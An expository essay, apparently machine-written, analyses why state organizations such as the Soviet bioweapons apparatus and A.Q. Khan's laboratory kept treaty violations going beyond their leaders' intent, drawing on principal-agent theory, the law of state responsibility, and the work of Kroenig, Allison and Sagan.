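# How military and bureaucratic organizations keep treaty violations going beyond their leaders' intent

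## What it means for a violation to go beyond a leader's intent

Governments sign arms-control treaties on behalf of whole states, but the people who run the laboratories, armed services and agencies that must keep the treaties have their own interests. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, cut nuclear and conventional arms while a banned germ weapons program continued under his government. Pakistan's government said the scientist A.Q. Khan had acted alone in selling the country's centrifuge technology (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs). Both cases raise the questions of how far officials can carry an activity their leader did not want and how an outsider could find out.

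### Leaders, organizations and delegation

A leader here is the person or small group with final political authority in a state, such as a president, a general secretary or a cabinet. An organization is a ministry, armed service, laboratory or intelligence agency with its own staff, budget and career system. Economists and political scientists call the leader the principal and the organization the agent. The principal delegates a task to the agent, which usually knows more about it than the principal does.

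Delegation goes wrong when the agent knows more than the leader and wants something different. A general who shares the president's aims can keep secrets without doing much harm, and a general with other aims can do little if the president sees everything. When the general has other aims and the president sees little, the president has to keep control through audits, inspections, informants or threats of dismissal, each of which takes time, costs money or damages goodwill.

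In a state, delegation also passes through several levels. A president instructs a defence minister, the minister instructs a directorate, the directorate instructs an institute, and reports come back up the same way. If four officials stand between the laboratory and the president, and each passes on nine in ten unwelcome facts, about a third of those facts never reach the president (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), although no one in the chain has hidden much. Secret programs also use compartmentation, which splits the work so that each person knows only the part he or she needs. This removes the colleagues who could have contradicted a false report.

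### Five grades of leader involvement

A leader can take several positions between ordering a violation and forbidding it. The table gives five grades and applies them to an invented case in which a state has signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles, but an army design bureau is building them anyway.

| Grade | The leader's part | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Commanded the violation | The president signs a secret decree for forty missiles. |
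| Approved | Agreed to it in outline | The defence minister asks to "keep the option open", and the president says yes without discussing numbers. |
| Tolerated | Let it pass without asking | The president notices an odd line in the army's budget, guesses what it pays for and turns the page. |
| Deceived | Believed a false account | The president asks about the bureau, and the generals answer that it builds weather rockets. |
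| Defied | Had forbidden it | The president orders the bureau to close, and the generals move the production line to another town. |

A violation the leader ordered is within the leader's intent, and one that defied the leader is outside it. The cases in between are harder to place. A president who approved "the option" may have had four missiles in mind and got forty, so that the violation exceeded the intent in size but not in kind. A president who tolerated the work had no settled intent to exceed. Deception is the easiest case to misread, because it does not establish that the leader was opposed. Generals may lie to a president who would have agreed if asked, and they may even do so to preserve the president's plausible deniability, the ability to credibly claim not to have known of an act.

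A grade also applies to one leader at one time, and a long program can run under several leaders. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of Soviet germ-weapons work at the end of 1971. Gorbachev inherited the expanded program, and the grade that fits Brezhnev may not fit him.

### What evidence would tell the grades apart

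A signed decree is the best evidence that a leader ordered a violation, but the lack of one proves little, since a leader who wants deniability will give the order aloud. Budget lines show that somebody high up provided the money, but if the heading is vague, the person who signed may not have known its purpose. The size of a program can also be evidence that leaders approved it. Leitenberg puts the Soviet program after 1972 at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread over three ministries and Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that hid much of the research. It is hard to see how officials could have paid for that many sites for two decades without at least outline approval from the political leadership.

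Minutes and draft papers show who knew about a violation and who could object. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that in January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution proposing a little more openness about germ weapons. The defence minister protested, and a deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording within days. The exchange shows that people in both ministries knew something about the weapons and that the defence ministry could overrule the foreign ministry. It does not show what Gorbachev had heard by then.

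To establish what a leader knew, a historian needs memos addressed to him. Lev Zaikov, the member of the ruling Politburo who oversaw military industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons program on 15 May 1990, so Gorbachev had some details in writing by that day at the latest. Hoffman judges the memo a very selective account, which makes it evidence that officials were misleading Gorbachev even as they informed him. Historians therefore need to compare such a memo with what its writer knew.

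Whether a leader later punishes those responsible is the weakest of these signs, because both punishment and its absence can have more than one explanation. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet collapse, promised American and British leaders that he would dismiss the officers who had run the program, but Leitenberg reports that they kept their posts. A leader might keep such officers because he had quietly accepted their work or because he was too weak to remove them. Public punishment can also mislead, since a government that ordered an act has reason to blame a subordinate for it.

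### What the two treaties forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else obtain them. Article IV requires each member to take the national measures necessary to prevent such work on its territory or under its control. The treaty provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto, to investigate under Article VI. The original British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but Leitenberg reports that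 the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they negotiated the final text. A military laboratory could therefore study dangerous germs and describe the work as vaccine research, and foreign governments had no right to inspect it. Members are still arguing about verification. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a post by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, a working group whose agenda includes compliance and verification had five negotiating days left to complete its report for a review conference in 2027.

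The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, counts members that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and all others as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Article I bars nuclear-weapon members from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon members from making or acquiring such weapons and from seeking or receiving help in making them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon members, but not nuclear-weapon members, to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN system's nuclear inspectorate. The agreement must cover all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, and in practice inspectors compare the state's accounts of its uranium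 and plutonium with what they find. This is far more verification than BWC members accept. Inspections work best at declared sites, however, and inspectors cannot check a hidden centrifuge plant until somebody tells them where it is.

### Who answers for an unauthorized violation

A state can be legally responsible for a banned program that its leaders did not know about. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that the UN General Assembly created to codify international law, set out the relevant rules in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, though lawyers generally treat them as a statement of customary law. They say that a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs,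 at every level of the hierarchy. Under Article 7, when an organ acts in its official capacity, its conduct remains the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions".

The rule that a state is responsible for its agents' official acts, even when they defy their leader, grew out of a problem of proof. In 1898 Italy, then in a dispute with Peru, asked other governments for their view. Spain answered that any other rule would authorize abuse, because in most cases there was no practical way to show whether an agent had acted on orders. The leading precedent is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. The commission that heard the claim held that Mexico was responsible even if the officers had acted outside their authority and their superiors had countermanded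 an order, since the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them.

Moving the work to another body does not free a state of responsibility either, because the International Law Commission treats ministries, state corporations and similar bodies as parts of one state, even when domestic law gives them separate standing. Biopreparat's civilian label therefore gave the Soviet Union no legal protection. A state is responsible for an official who breaks orders while appearing to act with official authority, but not for one who acts purely as a private person. A government that blames a lone individual is in effect claiming this exception for private conduct. The Commission's commentary narrows the exception for systematic or recurrent conduct, reasoning that the state knew or should have known about it and should have taken steps to prevent it.

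According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state's act is enough to violate a treaty, whatever the state intended, unless the treaty itself requires a mental element. Failing to act can also be enough. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for mines in its waters because Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and warned nobody. Similarly, a government that promised under Article IV of the BWC to prevent germ-weapons work has arguably broken that promise if it never checked for such work. Voters or another president may therefore excuse a leader who did not know about a violation, but the state is still legally responsible.

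Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the responsible state must end the breach and make full reparation, and injured states may take countermeasures against it. These legal consequences fall on the state as a whole, and the directorate or laboratory that did the work may hardly notice them.

Attribution matters only if the state had an obligation to break, and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Under Article 13 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it when the act occurs. Khan's sales therefore put the buyers that had joined the NPT in breach of its Article II, which forbids them to seek or receive such help, but Pakistan would not have violated the treaty even if its leaders had ordered every shipment. Assisting the buyers' breaches does not change this, because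 Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding a wrongful act only if the act would also have been wrongful for the aiding state. The sales are still relevant here because whether a weapons laboratory acted for its government or without its knowledge is the same question whichever state broke the treaty.

### Three explanations

Legally, it can be enough to attribute a violation to the state, but a foreign government that wants the violation to end also has to know who inside the state keeps it going. There are three competing answers. The first is that leaders decide and organizations carry out their decisions, so a violation lasts because successive leaders judge it worth the risk, and their denials are part of the policy. The second is that organizations pursue violations for their own reasons, including budgets, careers and a belief that they understand the threat better than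 politicians do. Their staff may also expect to outlast the leader, and so give more weight to distant gains. The third is that leaders avoid learning what their organizations do, or want to know but cannot check.

Each explanation implies a different response to new leaders, orders or information. If leaders decide on the violation, a new leader with different aims should change the program, and a clear order should end it. If organizations drive the violation, it should outlast changes of leader and continue despite orders to stop, under a new cover story or at a new site. If leaders cannot check what is happening, a full account from an independent source, such as a defector or a foreign intelligence service, should prompt them to act. Leaders who had been avoiding the knowledge would find a reason to dismiss the same account.

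The explanations also differ on who is lying to whom. A leader who directs the violation lies to foreign governments with the organization's help. If the organization is pursuing its own agenda, its members also lie to the leader, who may then unknowingly repeat the lie to foreign governments. If leaders prefer not to know, hardly anyone needs to lie, because nobody asks about the violation or keeps a record of it.

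One program can supply evidence for all three. In Leitenberg's account of the Soviet case, the Central Committee approved the expansion, and a small circle of senior scientists, officers and weapons officials kept the work going. Leitenberg also reports that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, who nevertheless knew the program existed and denied it to foreign leaders.

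## The view that leaders decide and organizations carry out

The simplest explanation for a lasting violation is that the leader wants it. Political scientists call this treating the state as a unitary actor, or single decision-maker. People who hold this view accept that ministries quarrel and officials lie, but they argue that a banned weapons program is too large, expensive and dangerous for any organization to keep going for long without consent from the top. If they are right, a government that discovers another state's violation should treat it as policy and pressure the leader.

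### Why a secret program needs the leader

A laboratory can hide a few forbidden experiments in its ordinary budget, but a production plant is much harder to hide because it needs land, electricity, guards, imported machinery and hundreds of skilled people whom other employers also want. In most states, only the leader or a body that answers directly to the leader can take all of these from the organizations that have them. In Pakistan, for example, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave A.Q. Khan autonomous control of uranium enrichment after conflicts at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, and Khan founded the laboratory that later became Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). The Commission continued its own nuclear work in competition with him. It had good reason to complain about Khan, but only the prime minister could have given the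 program back.

Such rivalry also helps leaders find things out, because auditors, customs officers, competing laboratories and the security services can all gain favour by reporting a colleague's secret project. If three such bodies each had a 10% chance per year of discovering and reporting an unauthorized program, the chance that the leader would hear nothing would be 0.9³, or 73%, in one year and about 4% over ten years. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three bodies act independently. If they share an interest in the program, or if one of them is guarding it, ten years without a report becomes much more likely.

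Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, applies this reasoning to Pakistan. The army guarded the country's nuclear sites and the main spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence, watched them, so Mishra finds it inconceivable that Khan could have sent equipment abroad without approval from other official bodies. This is a good argument that some officers knew, but weaker evidence that the president or prime minister did, because they depended on those officers for information.

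Officials who act without orders also put themselves in danger. An officer who breaks a treaty without orders risks being discovered by his own government as well as foreign ones, and he has nobody to protect him if his own government finds out. If the violation brings sanctions or war, the leader will want someone to blame and can truthfully blame the officer. Leaders also control appointments, so an ambitious officer can usually do better by pleasing them. The risk would be worth taking only if an organization expected a very large gain or a very small chance of punishment, and people who hold this view doubt that either is common.

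### Kroenig's study of nuclear assistance

The most systematic evidence for this view comes from the political scientist Matthew Kroenig. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) asked why states with nuclear technology give it to states without it. The usual explanation was that poor states might sell it. Kroenig argued that states help others towards the bomb when doing so hurts a rival more than it hurts themselves.

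In *Exporting the Bomb*, a short text adapted from a talk about the book, Kroenig (2010) calls a state powerful relative to another if it could put ground troops there. He argues that such a state loses when the other gets the bomb. It can no longer intervene safely, its threats become less credible, and regional crises may draw it in. It also has to spend diplomatic and intelligence effort on the new arsenal, and its allies need its protection less once they have weapons of their own. A state too weak to invade has none of these advantages to lose, and it may gain if the bomb ties down a stronger rival.

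Kroenig drew three predictions from this. The more powerful a state is relative to a possible recipient, the less likely it should be to help. It should be more likely to help a recipient that shares one of its enemies. It should be less likely to help if it depends on a superpower for its security, because superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere and press their clients to prevent it. French help to Israel between 1959 and 1965 is one of his main examples. Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser was Israel's enemy and supported the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. France built a reactor and a plutonium plant for Israel at Dimona, supplied a weapon design and let Israelis observe its nuclear tests, although the United States was firmly opposed.

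To test the predictions, Kroenig assembled data on transfers between 1951 and 2000. He counted only what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, or help in building plants that could produce them. He left out reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges and missiles. In a companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) says he began with an online database kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, added histories of individual weapons programs and required at least two sources for each case. His list has 12 recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997, and 14 supplier-recipient pairs. France was the supplier in five pairs, China and Pakistan in three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany in one each.

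According to the summary in Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), all three predictions held. NPT members were also less likely to supply help, and economic motives appeared to matter little.

In the companion article, Kroenig followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and used a hazard model to estimate how much sensitive assistance changed a country's risk of getting the bomb in any year. With wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances held constant, assistance raised the risk by more than 700%. When he compared only countries that closely resembled each other, the increase was more than 1,200%. These figures give some support to the unitary view, because leaders have more reason to control an activity that changes who gets the bomb. However, only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received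 such help. Kroenig reports that the effect is no longer statistically significant if he removes any two of the three.

Some of the cases also show governments changing their minds, as one would expect if leaders decide. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960 and then concluded that a nuclear-armed China would harm its interests. Argentina agreed to supply Libya with plutonium facilities in 1985 and dropped the plan under American pressure, according to George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb*. But both were dealings between governments, which the supplier could end by refusing to deliver. A leader would find it harder to stop a program that an organization was already hiding.

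### Disputes over the coding

A data set that records transfers by country cannot show who inside the country made the decision. Kroenig defines sensitive assistance as state-sponsored, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, so he had to judge whether a state was behind each transfer before analysing any of them. If he counted a sale that an official had made without permission, the data would record it as the state's strategic choice even though no leader had chosen it.

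Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea account for three of the 14 pairs. Kroenig calls them state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term" and cites three published accounts as evidence that heads of state and army chiefs supported them. David Albright, who has also written a book on the network, spoke alongside Kroenig at the Carnegie Endowment (2010). He judged that the transfers to North Korea had some support from higher up, but that the Pakistani government had not approved those to Libya or most of those to Iran. If he is right, Libya does not belong in the data, Iran is doubtful, and only North Korea clearly belongs.

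Kroenig attributes the sales to Pakistan's estrangement from the United States, but the dates also fit this explanation poorly. He dates the sales from 1987 to 2002. In 1987 the two governments were still jointly backing the Afghan resistance to Soviet troops, and by the end of 2001 they were partners again.

Kroenig's defenders can answer that the pattern of transfers is evidence for his view. If officials had been selling to whoever paid, shared enemies should not have predicted who received the technology. This answer has some force, but an army usually has the same enemies as its government. Officers who sell technology on their own account may well prefer buyers they would like to see armed, and their sales would then look just like a leader's strategy. Shared enemies also do not obviously explain some transfers, such as the reprocessing help France gave to Japan in 1971 and to Egypt,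 Israel's old enemy, in 1980.

Michael complains that Kroenig neglects money. He cites North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's help to Iran, and observes that money held Khan's network together even if Pakistan's government saw strategic gains in it. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. North Korea may have given Syria a reactor, which Kroenig does not count as sensitive, and the help came after his data end. His results therefore leave open how much money matters in the rest of the nuclear trade. Matthew Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), argues that suppliers also use civilian cooperation strategically. It finds that civilian help makes a recipient more willing to start a weapons program, partly because it creates a nuclear bureaucracy. Kroenig, by contrast, found that reactor aid went with a slightly lower chance of getting the bomb.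 If Fuhrmann is right, organizations contribute to proliferation in a way that a study of governments' motives will miss.

### What a denial is worth

When a violation comes to light, a leader may deny having ordered it and blame a subordinate. Guilty and innocent leaders both have reason to do this, so the denial should hardly change an outsider's mind. The outsider can calculate the small change using Bayes' rule, which gives how much evidence should change a probability.

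Suppose an analyst starts at 50% that an act was unauthorized. Suppose also that leaders deny 95% of the acts they ordered and 100% of the acts they did not. In 200 cases, half of them ordered and half unauthorized, the analyst would hear 95 false denials and 100 true ones. The chance that a denied act was unauthorized is then 100 out of 195, or 51%. The same method works for other things a leader might do, each taken alone:

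| What the leader does | Share of ordered cases | Share of unauthorized cases | Chance the act was unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies ordering it | 95% | 100% | 51% |
| Refuses outsiders access to the culprit | 90% | 40% | 31% |
| Grants outsiders access to the culprit | 10% | 60% | 86% |

All the shares are assumed. In this example, access is better evidence than denial because a leader who gave the order has more to fear from access.

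The estimate after a refusal depends heavily on the 40% figure, which may be too low. A leader who did not order the violation may still want to protect other secrets that the culprit knows. Pakistan's foreign ministry declared the Khan case closed in May 2006, and the government denied outsiders access to Khan and to Mohammed Farooq, who had run overseas procurement at KRL. Mishra reports that Chinese officials had urged President Pervez Musharraf to end the affair because they feared Khan would reveal their own links with his network. If reasons like this led leaders to refuse access in 80% of unauthorized cases, a refusal would move the estimate only from 50% to 47%.

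A confession is also weak evidence of who was responsible when the government has power over the person confessing. On 4 February 2004 Khan told Pakistani television viewers that the activities were "invariably initiated at my behest", as quoted in an article on the case by Christopher Clary. Pakistan's government could have obtained that statement whether Khan had acted alone or was taking the blame for his superiors.

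Foreign governments may have their own reasons to accept Pakistan's account of the Khan network. Perkovich (2006), reviewing a book on the network, observed that people who write Khan off as an evil individual can treat his deeds as peculiar sins that reveal no flaw in the international system. The governments' agreement therefore does not independently confirm Pakistan's account.

### Approval given long ago

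The main objection to the unitary view is that a leader who approves a program may not know what it does twenty years later. By then the program may have new products, managers and customers, and the state may have a new leader. Bhutto gave Khan autonomy so that Pakistan could enrich uranium for itself. He lost power in 1977 and died in 1979, eight years before Khan's network made its offer to Iran. *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, a notice by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a master's thesis in which Clary traces the export business to Pakistan's own procurement network of the 1970s and 1980s. Clary concludes that the technology had escaped the state's oversight and control. If he is right, the decision that made the exports possible was not a decision to export. The Soviet decision in 1971 to expand the germ-weapons program raises the same problem.

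People who hold the unitary view reply that leaders approve a program many times, because it needs money every year. Each budget and each change of leader is a chance to ask what the money buys, and a leader who keeps paying without asking has chosen to leave the program alone. Leaders can also withdraw the autonomy they grant a laboratory. Musharraf removed Khan from KRL in 2001, although Khan was a national hero. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote in his endorsement of Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* that governments do not sell nuclear technology "in a fit of strategic absentmindedness".

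This reply works better for an expensive program than for a cheap one. A leader who pays for dozens of factories has many chances to ask about them. A sale of drawings and centrifuge parts may cost the treasury almost nothing and never appear in a budget. It can also bring in enough money that the organization no longer needs the leader's approval every year. According to Mishra, Libyan officials said they paid Khan's network more than $50 million.

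Anyone who makes this reply must also accept that a leader who keeps funding a program without asking about it has tolerated the violation, not ordered it. If foreign governments ask him to declare the program, they cannot assume that he could describe it accurately.

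## The view that organizations pursue violations for their own reasons

When a leader funds a program without asking about it, its managers decide what it does. According to the organizational view, these managers have their own reasons for keeping a banned program alive, and those reasons remain after the leader signs a treaty. If this view is right, foreign governments that pressure only the leader may be targeting someone who neither started the violation nor knows how to end it.

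### Allison's models of government action

The best-known statement of this view is Allison (1969), *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which examines the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison argued that most analysts explain such events as the choices of a single rational player, which is the unitary view. He compared these analysts to someone watching a chess game on a screen who cannot see who is moving the pieces. The watcher assumes one player with a plan, but after several games might suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or a group of players with different aims who bargain over every move.

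Allison's organizational process model treats a government as a loose alliance of organizations that mostly do what they already know how to do. Staff follow standard procedures, and planners start from last year's budget and adjust it slightly, so the best forecast of what a state will do tomorrow is what its organizations are doing today. Leaders can interrupt this activity but cannot direct it from day to day, and Allison expected each organization to give them incomplete and distorted information about its own work. He quoted Franklin Roosevelt's complaint that changing the Navy was like punching a feather bed until he was worn out, only to find the bed just as it had been before.

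Allison proposed that organizations continue a program even after its costs begin to outweigh its benefits, because they have their own stake in it. If a state signs a ban while a program is running, an analyst using this model would therefore expect the work to continue, since the laboratories are open, the staff are on the payroll, and next year's plan starts from this year's. Diplomats may describe the state's policy differently after the signature, but little will change in a laboratory until someone rewrites its orders and budget. The model is worse at explaining why a state would suddenly expand a banned program many times over, as the Soviet Union did after 1971, because Allison expected dramatic change only after a major crisis.

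In Allison's bureaucratic politics model, the people at the top bargain with one another. Each official's view of an issue depends largely on the job he holds, and the outcome may be something that none of them wanted. Allison also noticed that a leader who needs many colleagues to agree has reason to keep a decision vague, while whoever must enforce it needs it to be clear. If a president ordered all laboratories to "respect the treaty", the foreign minister could take this as a ban on weapons work and the defence minister as permission to continue research. An analyst using this model would expect the fate of a banned program to depend on who attends the meeting, how skilfully they bargain and what else the leader has to deal with that week.

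The evidence in Allison's own case varies in strength, but the planning of the air strike is good evidence that an organization can narrow a leader's choices without disobeying him. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a strike limited to the missiles. The Air Force proposed as many as 500 sorties, which would also have hit airports and storage depots, and its commander for such operations told Kennedy that he could promise no more than 90% effectiveness. Air Force planners had never studied the limited strike in detail, because they classed the missiles as mobile and assumed that only extensive bombing would destroy them. Civilian experts later found that the missiles took six days to move, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

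Allison's evidence of disobedience is weaker. He concluded that the Navy had not moved the blockade line closer to Cuba as Kennedy had ordered, but he inferred this mainly from where sailors boarded one freighter, and he called such alternative accounts somewhat speculative. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, the historian Barton Bernstein judged that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Allison described his propositions about organizations as tendencies, and they are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for determining who was responsible.

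### Sagan's explanation of nuclear programs

Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. The usual explanation was that states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, proposed two alternatives. In one, leaders want the bomb as a symbol of a modern state. In the other, his domestic politics model, states build the bomb because it serves the interests of particular people inside the state, whether or not it serves the state.

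Sagan found three groups that commonly push for a bomb: officials and scientists in the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose party or voters favour it. Scientists propose a weapon because the work is exciting and brings their laboratories money and prestige. They then find or create a military sponsor, and together they win over politicians by shaping what those politicians believe about the threat and the cost. In this model, backers use a foreign threat to win support for a program they already wanted.

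Sagan's main example is India. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an Indian one, partly because of an estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, campaigned for it, claiming that India could build a bomb in 18 months and an arsenal of 50 for less than $21 million. His figure left out the cost of the reactors and plutonium separation plants. Shastri compromised and allowed a secret project to prepare a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. In 1974 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test on the advice of a small circle of advisers and scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how the bomb would affect their war plans, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion. Sagan argues that a government responding mainly to a military threat would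 have consulted the armed services. He concedes that there is no firm evidence of Gandhi's motives.

In South Africa, too, the mining and nuclear industries wanted nuclear explosives for their own reasons, which were mining and scientific prestige, and the military purpose came later. President F.W. de Klerk said in 1993 that the country had built nuclear weapons because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, and that the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 had made the danger more pressing. Sagan points out that the Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and that Prime Minister John Vorster approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974, before the Cuban troops arrived. Senior officials in the program said that no one had consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft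 to deliver.

Neither India nor South Africa belonged to the NPT at the time, so neither program violated it. Applied to a banned weapon, however, Sagan's model would predict a violation wherever a laboratory and a military sponsor both stand to gain, with the leader consenting late and on their terms. Because the leader has approved such a violation, the organizational view does not depend on disobedience. Officials may never need to disobey if they decide what the leader hears and which options he sees.

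Sagan admits that no well-developed theory explains when such coalitions form or when they win. Without one, researchers can easily find a coalition behind a program after the fact but struggle to predict the next one. A later reply, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several historical cases and concludes that domestic politics matters but cannot replace the security explanation, because security concerns shape domestic politics. The two positions overlap, since a threat may explain why politicians were willing to buy a weapon, while a coalition explains why they bought that particular weapon when they did.

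### How officials keep a banned program going

Budgets and careers give many people a reason to continue a violation. If a state closes a secret program, its staff lose their jobs or status, whereas the benefits of keeping a treaty are spread across the whole country. Soviet biologists particularly needed money around 1970, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would fall much further behind the West and probably decided that promising military benefits was the fastest way to catch up. People credit him with saying that the Central Committee would refuse to fund ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas does not vouch for the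 remark. Nearly all the weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the program's most influential advocate, and several said that germ weapons research did not interest him personally.

Once the Soviet biological weapons program had grown, officials in many institutions had something to lose from its closure. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, names the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the KGB as participants.

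People in a banned program may also believe that the enemy is cheating. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive germ-weapons program in November 1969, but KGB officers told scientists in secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still doing such work and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons facilities and complained that it was superficial. Soviet advocates of germ weapons dismissed any evidence of closure by saying that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, a claim that tours of the empty laboratories could not refute.

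American officials made it easier to believe that the United States was continuing a covert offensive program. Leitenberg reports that the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to send false messages to that effect after November 1969. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg's book with Zilinskas, says the messages may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the messages did not affect the decision to violate the BWC. He adds that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention them, but documents written fifteen years after a decision are weak evidence of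 what prompted it. Whether the belief was sincere may matter less than it seems, because although some of the scientists thought the KGB briefings were crude, a colleague with doubts could still use them as a reason to keep quiet.

Compartmentation keeps officers who might object to a program, for example as a waste of money, from learning that it exists. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet germ-weapons program was classified more highly than the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet military planners and analysts about how the Soviet Union had built its forces. The two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological", which Zilinskas takes as a sign of how few people knew about the program. But the planners may have preferred not to discuss an illegal program, and by his own estimate about 90%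 of the material concerned nuclear weapons and their delivery.

Officials can also control what the leader is told about the outside world. Zilinskas reports many known cases in which Soviet military intelligence gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures for American forces. The General Staff passed them to the Politburo, which paid for the weapons that the figures seemed to justify. A Soviet analyst told the American researchers that the General Staff both defined the threat and, in effect, chose the forces to meet it, with almost no political oversight. A leader in this position could read every report and approve every request, yet still be carrying out the policy of the people who wrote the reports. Bhabha's low estimate for an Indian arsenal was less effective because Shastri had another figure to compare it with.

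Finally, staff often outlast leaders, so they can wait for an unfriendly one to leave. General Yefim Smirnov ran the military side of the Soviet germ-weapons program from 1954 until he retired in 1985, first in an older directorate and then in its successor, the Fifteenth Directorate. He served under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and the leaders who followed.

### How time horizons change the decision

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much this difference in staying power can matter. A secret program will yield a benefit of 100 after ten years, but only to those still in place. Each year there is a 5% chance that a foreign government exposes the program, which ends it and imposes a loss on whoever is in place at the time.

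Suppose the leader has an 80% chance each year of staying in office and would lose 100 if the program were exposed. The chance that he is still in office and the program is still secret after one year is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. After ten years it is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, so the payoff is worth about 6 to him. His expected loss in the first year is 0.80 × 0.05 × 100, or 4. In the second year it is 0.76 × 4, or about 3, because the leader and the secret must both have survived the first year. Over ten years his expected losses total about 16. He expects to lose more than he gains, so he stops the program.

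The organization has a 98% chance of staying each year and would lose only 30, because the public blames the leader. By the same calculation, its expected gain is about 49 and its expected loss is about 11.

| Who decides | Yearly chance of staying | Cost if exposed | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80% | 100 | 6 | 16 | Stops |
| Organization | 98% | 30 | 49 | 11 | Continues |
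| Organization bearing the full cost | 98% | 100 | 49 | 36 | Continues |

The last row shows that the organization would continue even if it shared the blame and lost as much from exposure as the leader, because it expects to be there for the payoff and he does not. It would stop only if its loss from exposure exceeded about 135.

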